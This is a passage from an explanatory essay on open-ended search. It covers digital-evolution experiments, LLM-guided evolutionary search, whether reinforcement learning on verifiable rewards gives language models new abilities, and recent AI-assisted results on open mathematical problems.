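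They measured order by changing each remaining weight slightly and using a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. On all three pictures they tried, their method produced some weights that passed this test, while three standard ways of shrinking a network produced none. The best number of layers also differed from picture to picture. Differences in wiring therefore accounted for part of the contrast between evolution and gradient descent.

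*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) changes the score instead. It trains a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's internal activity. The first network must then do its task while keeping that activity easy to reconstruct, which favors regular patterns. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more orderly neurons.

They also tried the method on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Without the second network, a transformer learned its training examples in fewer than 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve new ones. The best version of the method cut the median number of steps by a factor of about 12, not counting the training of the second network. Although Lehman and Stanley had made the case against objectives, they and their two coauthors now think that a suitable penalty may lead gradient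 descent to good representations without an open-ended search.

### Digital organisms and a function with many parts

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested what happens when intermediate steps are not rewarded. The experiments used Avida, software in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Each population had room for 3,600 of these digital organisms. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 let it copy itself and 35 did nothing. There were 26 possible instructions, and copying errors could replace, add or remove them.

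Organisms that performed logical operations on 32-bit strings ran faster and so had more offspring. The hardest of the nine operations was EQU, which compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The only logical instruction was "nand", which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. EQU needs at least five nands, plus instructions to move data, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. Performing an operation that needed at least *n* nands multiplied an organism's speed by 2ⁿ, so the simplest operations doubled it and EQU multiplied it by 32.

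| Operations that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---:|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and six or seven of the eight simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more variants, about 21.5 million each on average against 12.2 million. The difference between 0 and 23 successes out of 50 is far too large to be luck. Zero successes is still compatible with a chance of up to about 6% per population, and longer runs might have found EQU eventually.

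This supports the worry about the coconut robot, whose reward also comes only at the end. The results count equally against the idea that every step needs a reward. The second row covers all 36 ways of leaving out one or two of the simpler operations, with ten populations for each. In every case at least one population evolved EQU, so no single operation was essential. As with staircase functions, a learner can cross gaps between rewarded steps if the gaps are short enough.

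Lenski and colleagues also traced one successful line of descent mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step, after a mix of mutations in which 45 were helpful, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful. The mutation just before EQU destroyed a simpler operation and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared, so the harmful step had been necessary. The same was true in two of the other 22 successful populations. Evolution could follow these paths because less fit organisms sometimes reproduce, which a method that accepted only improvements would not allow.

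The first organism in that line to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions for it, and 22 of those also served simpler operations. The earlier operations were useful in themselves, so selection preserved their parts until a mutation put them to a new use. The experimenters had decided which operations would be useful. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck", and answered that evolutionary theory requires simpler functions to be useful. This is another reason to reward a robot for general skills, such as lifting and striking, instead of looking for a perfect measure of progress toward opening coconuts.

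### A formal definition of open-endedness

Evolving EQU is a single achievement, and natural evolution has continued for billions of years. To say whether an artificial system could do the same, one needs a more exact definition of open-endedness. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* gives one in terms of an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce next. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting the *T*th product after studying the first *t*, and let E stand for an average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

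- **Novelty:** for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later product *T*′ with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- **Learnability:** whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

The first condition is that an observer who stops studying will always meet something harder to predict later. The second is that an observer who studies for longer will always predict better. Static fails the first condition because it gets no harder to predict once the observer knows that every pixel is random. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second because studying the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

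Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer's abilities. A series of aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which can't learn from them. A system can also be open-ended for a limited time. One of the paper's examples is AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants in a simulated world. It kept acquiring new abilities for about a month, then novelty leveled off because the range of tasks and the size of its network were limited. Another example is AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players. Its successive versions kept finding strategies that surprised experts, who could improve by studying them. Gradient descent trained both systems, so it can be part of an open-ended process, at least within a narrow domain or for a limited time.

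A system can meet both conditions even if its later products become barely harder to predict. Suppose the error were (1 − 1/*T*)(1 + 1/*t*). It always rises as *T* grows and falls as *t* grows, so the system counts as open-ended. Yet from the hundredth product onward, the error for any fixed *t* can rise by only about 1% more. The definition also concerns only what an observer can predict, so it doesn't show whether a product was already implicit in the system's rules.

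### Whether artificial life always stalls

Roli and colleagues say that every evolutionary simulation so far, most notably Avida and its predecessor Tierra, has gotten stuck at some level of complexity. They argue that this happens because a digital organism can feed only on what the programmers defined as food, so it explores a large but fixed set of combinations. They conclude that truly open-ended evolution needs living agents that can find new affordances.

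The observation is largely right. No simulation has produced anything like the range of living things, and *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) still describes creating credibly open-ended artificial systems as an unsolved problem.

The explanation is less secure, because size and time could also account for the stalling. Lenski's populations had 3,600 members and ran for the equivalent of about 16,000 generations of the ancestor. Earth has something like 10³⁰ microbes, and life has been evolving for more than three billion years. Avida's world is also very simple. It has nine rewarded operations, and an organism that performs all of them has little left to discover. The hide-and-seek agents also ran out of new strategies in a small world. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to make a simulation many times larger. If progress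 then stalled at a higher level, there would be less reason to attribute the stalling to the algorithms themselves.

Simulations have also produced things their designers did not put in. Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, started with a self-copying program of 80 instructions. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the code for copying and used their neighbors' instead. Roli and colleagues count such cases as new combinations of what the simulation already allowed, but natural parasites are also combinations of what chemistry allows.

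Ray and Lenski both started with a program that could copy itself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google instead filled a computer's memory with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes, some of which happened to be valid instructions. At each turn, the computer joined two random strings, ran them as a single program that could overwrite itself, and separated them again. Although nothing measured success, self-copying programs appeared and took over within 16,000 rounds in about 40% of the runs, and then competed with one another.

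This experiment shows that self-copying, and with it natural selection, can arise on an ordinary computer without anyone specifying either. The programmers did provide something essential, though, because the instruction set included commands for copying a byte from one place to another. The experiment is also mainly about how evolution begins. It doesn't show that the programs would have kept growing more complex, which is the point in dispute.

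### Evolutionary search with language models

Random changes ruin most computer programs. Language models can suggest changes that usually make sense, so researchers have used them in place of random mutation. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic way to score it. The system picks earlier programs from an archive, shows them to a language model and asks it for an improvement. It then scores the result and stores it. The archive is based partly on MAP-Elites, so it keeps varied programs as well as the best one.

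AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method of that kind, Volker Strassen's 1969 method applied twice, needed 49. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about three quarters and improved on it in about a fifth. It also wrote a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

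The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues also presented in 2025, applies the idea to a program that writes software and edits its own code. An archive keeps the versions that still work. Its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a test with several programming languages. Newer models do far better without such a search, so the scores no longer matter much. But versions of the system that always built on the latest program did worse than the one with an archive. As in Avida, some ancestors of the best program scored lower than their parents.

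Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with random mutation and had a vision-language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, choose the pictures in place of human visitors. Each experiment ran for 2,000 sessions of 20 generations. The model produced recognisable cars and animals, but it also published dozens of near copies of the same foxes and fishbones. Its collection scored 0.614 on a measure of visual variety, compared with 0.612 for random choices and 0.681 for the human collection.

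Making a quarter of the choices random raised the score to 0.638, and giving the model 1,000 different personalities raised it to 0.665. These collections slightly beat the human one on a measure based on written descriptions of the pictures. However, 10 to 20% of their pictures were noisy patterns that nobody could interpret and that apparently confused the model writing the descriptions, so a measure of novelty can also mislead.

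How much gradient descent contributed to these discoveries depends on the system. In AlphaEvolve, a language model already trained by gradient descent suggested which changes to try, and its parameters stayed fixed during the search. People wrote the scoring program, and the archive preserved ideas that weren't yet the best. Results got worse when DeepMind's researchers removed the evolutionary part or used only a smaller language model, so neither a good source of suggestions nor a good archive was enough on its own.

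The matrix result relied more on gradients than the others did. AlphaEvolve started from a program that used a gradient-based search to find the numbers that define a multiplication method. The language model rewrote parts of that search, including its starting values and its measure of error, until gradient descent could reach a solution it had been missing. The final steps were local improvements of a score, but only after a different kind of search had found the right score to improve. This fits Lehman and Stanley's view that a fixed objective can keep a search from finding a solution, but it fits poorly with the broader idea that gradients contribute nothing to discovery.

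In the rebuilt Picbreeder, by contrast, the gradient-trained model only judged what random mutation produced, and its narrow preferences limited the search. The difference in results may come from the task as much as from the model's role. A matrix method is either correct or not, but nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture worth keeping. Finding new uses for objects falls between these two tasks. A robot can check whether a coconut is open, but it needs judgment more like that of Picbreeder's visitors to notice that a dropped nut or an odd-shaped stone is worth keeping for later.

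## Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities

A program can check the answer to a sum or run a piece of code to see whether it works, just as a robot can check whether a coconut is open. Developers use such checks to train language models further after the models have learned to predict text. If this training can teach a model to do something it could not do before, it might also teach a model to find new uses for objects. But if it only makes a model's best answers more frequent, the model won't find a use that it never proposed before the training.

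### Training on checkable answers

The method, which researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, usually repeats four steps:

1. Give the model a problem and have it write several answers, including its reasoning.
2. Check each final answer automatically. A correct one earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from the reward of each answer.
4. Take a small gradient step that makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

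Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and two are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are wrong, each counts 0. Training can therefore directly reinforce only what the model sometimes writes. But because the same parameters produce the answers to every problem, success on one problem can also change the answers to another.

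### Success in one try and in many

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* tries is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves problems A and B 2% of the time each. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model, one try | 2% | 2% | 2% |
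| Trained model, one try | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Base model, 256 tries | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Trained model, 256 tries | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for getting a reliable answer on the first try. But someone looking for a new use for an object may need only one good idea among hundreds, as long as the ideas are easy to test, and the base model in this example is better for that.

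### Base models overtake trained ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used six mathematics tests to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They tested mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, along with a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but with tens or hundreds of tries, the base models caught up and then passed them. On the Minerva test, the largest base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries. The results for programming and for questions about images were similar.

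A model given many tries can also guess correctly by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, the base model had solved 25 questions on which its accuracy was below 5%. For 24 of them, at least one answer had sound reasoning. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program had to pass a whole set of tests.

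Yue and colleagues concluded that models trained with reinforcement learning still reason within the limits of their base models. In a check of only two problems, the base model gave a high probability to the trained model's answers. Six versions of the training method produced similar results. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, which means learning to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries. Unlike reinforcement learning on a model's own answers, distillation brings in ideas from outside.

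### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would eventually give models abilities they lacked at the start. In 2025, a team including researchers at Nvidia reported that longer training did so on some tasks. Their method, ProRL, trains a model for an unusually long time. It penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, and periodically replaces that copy.

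Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, checked two versions of the ProRL model question by question, with 1,024 to 16,384 tries each. Four of the eight researchers had also worked on ProRL, so this was not an independent check, but its results are less favorable to the method. For the second version, the numbers of questions were:

| | Trained model solved it | Trained model did not |
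|---|---:|---:|
| Starting model solved it | 2,388 | 175 |
| Starting model did not | 48 | 793 |

The trained model solved 5.7% of the questions that the starting model had missed, but it failed 6.8% of those that the starting model had solved. Because the starting model had already solved three quarters of the questions, training lost more than three questions for each one it gained.

The results also varied by task. The first ProRL model solved 96% of a set of graph-coloring puzzles on the first try, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved them all when given 2,048 tries. On a task that involved counting animals' legs, the trained model solved 28% of the problems with one try, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 tries it solved 30% and the starting model solved 40%. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model stayed ahead up to the largest number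 of tries. Longer training therefore seems to have expanded the range of problems the model could solve with many tries on a few tasks, while reducing it overall.

### Combining known skills

A skill can be new even if its parts are not. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.1 to perform 25 string operations, each with a meaningless name such as "func_16". One operation removes vowels and another adds the reversed string to the end. Doing both in that order turns "robot" into "rbt" and then into "rbttbr".

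The model first learned each operation separately from worked examples. It then practiced combining two operations through reinforcement learning, which rewarded only a correct final string. The tests used operations that it had not combined in training. Its accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on combinations of three operations and from 1% to 15% on combinations of four. With five operations, its lead over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one try to about 25 points with 1,024 tries, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found.

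The model did not learn this skill from practicing single operations or from imitating its own correct answers to two-operation problems. The imitation training never got it above 2.6% on three-operation problems. Before the reinforcement learning, most of the model's answers to these problems ignored the need to combine several operations. Afterwards none did, and most of the remaining mistakes were in carrying out a single operation.

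The skill also transferred to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Without any reinforcement learning on the game, accuracy with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%, but only in a model that had already learned the game's basics. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown directly and found that they could produce solutions with structures absent from their training. The models learned balanced structures, such as (*a* + *b*) × (*c* − *d*), before lopsided ones. They remained unreliable on solutions with most of the operations on the right, such as *a* − (*b* × (*c* − *d*)). Pass@*k* alone would not reveal this weakness.

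Other experiments suggest that a model needs some practice in combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that learned two mathematical skills separately through reinforcement learning usually failed at problems that required both. *Composition-RL* (2026) compared training on ordinary problems with training on pairs of problems joined into one. Training on the joined problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. Practicing combinations can also improve the separate skills, according to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026).

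*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with the string experiment. Reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts helped only if the model had already seen worked examples with two parts. Without those examples, the model made no progress, even though it could solve each part separately. The difficulty of the practice problems may explain the difference. Llama practiced on combinations of only two operations, and it must have solved some of them by itself, because otherwise it would have had no reward to learn from. A model that starts with three-part problems may never solve one.

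The coconut robot's task also combines familiar actions, so these results suggest that if the robot sometimes succeeded at two-part tasks, such as picking up a nut and hitting it against something, it might learn longer ones. Even if what the language models learned is only combinatorial novelty in Roli and colleagues' sense, a fixed score and small gradient steps were enough to teach it.

### Tasks in which every sampled attempt fails

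Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for tasks that the starting model could not do at all. They adapted Manufactoria, a game about sorting robots that carry strips of colored tape, and invented a programming language for it. In one family of problems, a program had to accept every tape that contained a certain sequence of colors. Before training, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 tries at each of 100 test problems, and after training it solved all 100.

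A model that fails a problem in all 128 tries could still have a success rate of up to about 2.3% per try on that problem, at the 95% confidence level. But 12,800 failures across all 100 problems make an average rate above about one in 4,300 unlikely. For most practical purposes, a model that goes from such a low rate to nearly certain success has gained a new ability.

Rewarding only perfect programs produced no improvement, because none of the model's programs was perfect. The researchers first rewarded programs for the share of test cases they passed instead. This reward alone never made more than a tiny fraction of the programs perfect, but it gave the model a better starting point. When they switched back to rewarding only perfect programs, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%, much like the learning curves for parity.

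To give partial credit, the researchers had to know what a correct program should do with each tape, but not how to write one. Partial credit provides less help than labeling the intermediate steps would. Similarly, a designer could reward the robot for a dent or crack in the shell without knowing what would cause it.

Practice on a related family, which required matching patterns of colors, also led to success, but practice on an equally difficult family that treated the colors as binary digits did not. In a harder family of Manufactoria problems, even training with partial credit produced no perfect programs. In another experiment, the model learned to write simulations of bouncing balls, and its success rate rose from almost zero to between 60% and 70% on some new combinations of familiar features. It stayed near zero when the model had to recognise a different kind of motion, such as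 a ball that repeats its path perfectly.

### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the starting model could already solve 96.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a common mathematics test, within 256 tries, so few problems were left that could reveal a new ability. Yuan and colleagues add that averages over easy and hard problems can hide a new skill, and that training does little to encourage a skill if the model can already succeed without it.

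Longer training can also lower pass@256, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in 256 tries. Chen and colleagues note that if a model gets one of eight answers right, its estimated success rate is 1/8, so its estimated chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁵. More practice on that problem cannot noticeably raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of answers the model gives, including to other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, the average single-try success rate on two tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

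They also followed problems that the starting model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, but more problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell. Some of this movement could be luck, because a problem with a constant success rate of one in a thousand has a 23% chance of being solved at least once in 256 tries. But luck alone does not make losses more likely than gains.

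When Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight of its answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the starting model's level on difficult tests. The model could learn from these problems because the researchers gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and did not subtract the average reward, so training still made those answers less likely. Suppose one wrong answer has a probability of 50% and the right one 0.1%. If training cuts the wrong answer to 10% and the others grow in proportion, the right one rises to 0.18%. This helps with problems the model almost solves, but it would not make a one-in-a-billion answer common.

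Their final method, which largely ignores problems the model already solves, raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. That test has only 30 problems, so the gain is three problems. On three larger tests, pass@256 stayed the same or rose by less than half a percentage point, while ordinary training lowered it. Much of the loss that Yue and colleagues measured is therefore probably avoidable.

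Researchers also disagree about what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's limit as the set of problems it could solve at least once with unlimited tries. But Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every possible answer some probability. With unrestricted sampling, unlimited tries would therefore solve every problem that has a finite answer, and training could never add to the set. Many experiments exclude the least likely words from sampling, which can reduce an answer's probability to exactly zero, but whether this happens depends on the sampling settings as well as on what the model has learned. Limiting the number of tries makes it meaningful to ask whether training adds abilities, although the choice of limit is arbitrary.

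Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided much of this uncertainty by controlling everything their model learned. They first trained a small model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model first became more reliable at single rules, then began to combine several into one valid step, which it reused on other problems. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more tries. Training the model to imitate its own correct answers worked less well, because this also produced many invalid shortcuts.

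A similar effect appeared in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters that simplified logical circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model could find within 16 tries short solutions that it had rarely found within 1,024 before. New strategies appeared only if earlier training had already taught the model to organise the simple rules into procedures.

These results make it hard to maintain that reinforcement learning never takes a model beyond what its base model can practically do. Yue and colleagues were still right that common forms of this training mostly make existing successes more frequent and can reduce the range of problems a model solves. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that how severely the base model limits what training can achieve depends on the base model itself, the task and the length of training. *When RLVR Shrinks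 the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends setting separate goals for preserving rare solutions, strengthening reliable ones and discovering new ones, because a single reward for correct answers does not ensure all three.

### Training on a single open problem

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one problem at a time to find a single solution better than any known one, whereas most training is meant to produce a model that does well on many problems. Their method, TTT-Discover, keeps an archive like AlphaEvolve's but also changes the language model's parameters during the search. Each run used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, had 50 training steps of 512 attempts each, and cost about $500.

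The training favors exceptional results over a good average. For each starting solution from the archive, it tries to increase

log E[*e*^(β*R*)],

where *R* is the score of an attempt and β sets how strongly the best attempts count. If β is 50, an attempt that scores 1.1 gets about 148 times the weight of one that scores 1. Under the ordinary policy-gradient formula, it would get only 1.1 times the weight.

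One of the problems was Paul Erdős's minimum overlap problem from 1955. It involves splitting the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two sets of equal size, subtracting each number in the second set from each number in the first, and counting how often the most common difference occurs. The aim is to make this count as small as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} give the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} give four different results, so the count is 1. For large *n*, the smallest possible count is a fixed fraction of *n* that nobody knows exactly. TTT-Discover proved a new upper limit for this fraction.

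The table compares its results with those of people and of the same model without further training. The other three rows give the running times of programs for graphics chips, in microseconds. Lower values are better in every row.

| Problem | Best human result | Best of 25,600 tries, no training | TTT-Discover |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Erdős overlap limit | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| TriMul program, H100 chip | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
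| TriMul program, A100 chip | 4,532 | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| MLA-Decode program, MI300X chip | 1,654 | 2,286 | 1,669 |

On the overlap problem, repeated sampling alone beat AlphaEvolve's 0.380924, but TTT-Discover improved on the best human result by more than twice as much as sampling did. The gap between the two methods was much larger for the TriMul programs, which perform an operation used in predicting protein structures. With the same number of attempts, sampling did not come close to the best human program for either chip in the table.

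TTT-Discover also set records on another inequality, in a programming contest and on a problem in single-cell data analysis. These successes are more credible because the paper also reports failures. TTT-Discover did not beat the best results on a further inequality or on packing circles into a square, and its MLA-Decode program was no better than the best human one.

The comparison with sampling does not isolate the effect of gradient descent, because TTT-Discover could also build on earlier solutions from its archive. OpenEvolve, an open-source program similar to AlphaEvolve, used an archive without training and reached only 0.380965 on the overlap problem. But it ran out of space before finishing many of its answers, so comparing it with TTT-Discover is not quite fair.

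The organisers of the TriMul competition said the winning program's strategy resembled the best human ones but was carried out better. This fits the experiments on combining skills, in which training assembled familiar parts into something more effective. The method also needs a score that shows small improvements, such as running time, and the coconut robot has no such score. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a later method that trains only a small model, which suggests changes, while a larger model with fixed parameters writes the complete solutions.

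### Steps with almost no probability

A solution can be extremely unlikely even if none of its steps is. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time. It will complete the solution about once in ten million tries. If practice on shorter problems raises the rate for each step to 80%, the model will succeed about 11% of the time. The experiments on strings, circuits and joined problems suggest that reinforcement learning can produce this kind of improvement.

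A necessary step might instead have a probability of one in a billion. Sun and colleagues sampled 768 answers per training step, so at that rate the model would need about 1.3 million training steps on average to take the necessary step once. Until then, no reward could reinforce it directly. Practice on other problems would help only if it made that step more likely. Otherwise the model would need partial credit, a demonstration or some other source of new ideas.

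None of these experiments showed that rewards for final answers made a step common when its measured probability had started that small. The families of problems on which the model's success rate stayed at zero may have required such a step, but the model could also have failed for other reasons, such as its small size. The evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new combinations of fairly likely steps is thus much stronger than the evidence that it can teach steps the model would almost never take.

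Cracking a coconut on an engine block is probably a new combination of familiar ideas, because people have written a lot about hard edges, brittle shells and hitting one thing with another. A use that depended on a physical effect nobody had described would be harder for a model to discover, unless it could learn about the effect from its own experiments.

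## Proofs of open mathematical problems as a test of the argument

A problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades has no answer in a model's training text, and people can check a proposed proof line by line. Such problems therefore test whether a model can find something that nobody has described. Roli and colleagues themselves use mathematics as an example of an activity that is full of rules but that rules alone do not explain. They quote the mathematician William Byers, who wrote that mathematical creativity "does not come out of algorithmic thought". They also describe a riddle from a mathematics department's coffee room that looks like algebra but has a simple solution, which is to count the closed loops in the digits (two in an 8, one in a 6).

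Their main example is Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. Wiles compared the work to stumbling around a dark room and bumping into the furniture until he found the light switch, then moving on to the next dark room. Roli and colleagues call each such step an insight, neither a deduction nor an induction, and write that "the insight itself is not algorithmic". They accept that a finished proof is deductive. Their claim is about how people find one, so a program would have to find the steps itself, not just check a proof, to be evidence against it.

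### A map with no bad points

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. Squaring is a simple example. It sends both 3 and −3 to 9, and its slope is zero at 0, where numbers just to either side give the same result. According to the conjecture, every polynomial map that sends two inputs to the same output has a point where the slope is zero. For maps with several variables, the Jacobian determinant takes the place of the slope.

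The counterexample is a map that turns three numbers into three others. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map can be reversed near every point, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao notes that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that brute force was very unlikely to find it. A typical map of this degree has three polynomials with at most 120 adjustable coefficients each, but about 1,300 coefficients of its determinant would have to be zero.

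Mathematicians explained the map afterwards. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. The cubic (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) comes from three different pairs, because any of its three factors could be the linear one. If a pair changes slightly, its roots stay close to 1, 2 and 3, so it remains clear which root belongs to the linear factor. Multiplication can therefore send three inputs to one output without having a bad point, provided the two expressions share no root. Each pair has five coefficients, and imposing two suitable conditions leaves a three-dimensional set. Surprisingly, a polynomial change of variables turns this set into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for this.

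Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with a proof checker. They report that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the counterexample. The credit doesn't show how much guidance the model had. The case does show that being able to check an answer quickly can be of little help in deciding where to look for one.

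### A grid flattened from many dimensions

The human and machine contributions are easier to separate for a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid. In a grid of whole-number points, (1, 8) and (4, 7) both lie √65 from the origin, because 1 + 64 = 16 + 49 = 65. Changing signs and swapping coordinates gives 16 steps of this length. If the grid is shrunk until √65 becomes one unit, each point far from the edge is one unit from 16 others. Replacing 65 with 1,105 gives 32 steps, but the longer steps need a larger grid. The number of pairs therefore grows only slightly faster than *n*, and Erdős conjectured that the same is true of every arrangement.

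In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof. The model replaced ordinary whole numbers with those of larger number systems, which form grids in many dimensions. Keeping only one coordinate of each point, a complex number, flattens the grid onto the plane, and the special steps still have length one. If the grid has *f* complex dimensions, there are at most *A*ᶠ points and the number of pairs, counted in both directions, is at least *B*ᶠ, where *B* is greater than *A* and neither depends on *f*. Therefore

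twice the number of pairs ≥ *n*^(log *B* / log *A*).

The exponent is greater than 1 and doesn't shrink as the grid grows, which contradicts the conjecture. In the simplified proof it is about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The extra factor would reach 2 only if the number of points had about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the mathematician Will Sawin soon improved on the model's arrangement.

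Mathematicians already knew how to build the towers of number systems that the proof needs, but letting the number of dimensions grow without limit was new. The model had written in its reasoning that the best arrangements might involve equations of enormous degree, and that this was "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Alon and colleagues call this an insight. It looks much like the change of frame that Roli and colleagues think algorithms cannot make.

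People chose the problem, checked the proof and simplified it. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians who examined it, writes that no one intervened between giving the model the problem and receiving the solution. Another, Thomas Bloom, suggests that people had missed the solution because a mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, persist with other number systems, and know enough about those towers to finish. Bloom credits AI with "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

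Gowers proposes a rough measure of how much insight a proof takes. Suppose an expert could reconstruct the proof in time *t* after receiving *k* bits of hints. Without the hints, the expert could try every possible *k*-bit sequence, so the difficulty is something like 2ᵏ + *t*. Ten bits allow 1,024 sequences, and 40 bits allow about a trillion. "Look for a counterexample" might take little more than one bit. Gowers guesses that the unit distance problem needed only a short sequence, while a celebrated human proof about a related problem would have needed a much longer one. On this view, a light switch is a hint that the searcher has to find alone, and people and programs differ in how efficiently they search.

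A second system seems to have found the same switches. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a team of AI agents, based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and without internet access, that worked on the problem after OpenAI's announcement. The team arrived at the central construction over 15 rounds, carrying partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. Like Go-Explore's archive, this record let the system return to promising ideas without having to find them again.

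### From counterexamples to proofs

Gowers at first thought the conjecture had been proved, and was relieved to learn that it had been disproved. A computer could conceivably find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, without any deep insight. But he expected AI to soon produce results that would be harder to explain away.

In October, OpenAI released several hundred results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. A unique game is a puzzle in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture is, roughly, that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from those in which almost none can. It implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can improve even slightly on the standard approximations unless P = NP.

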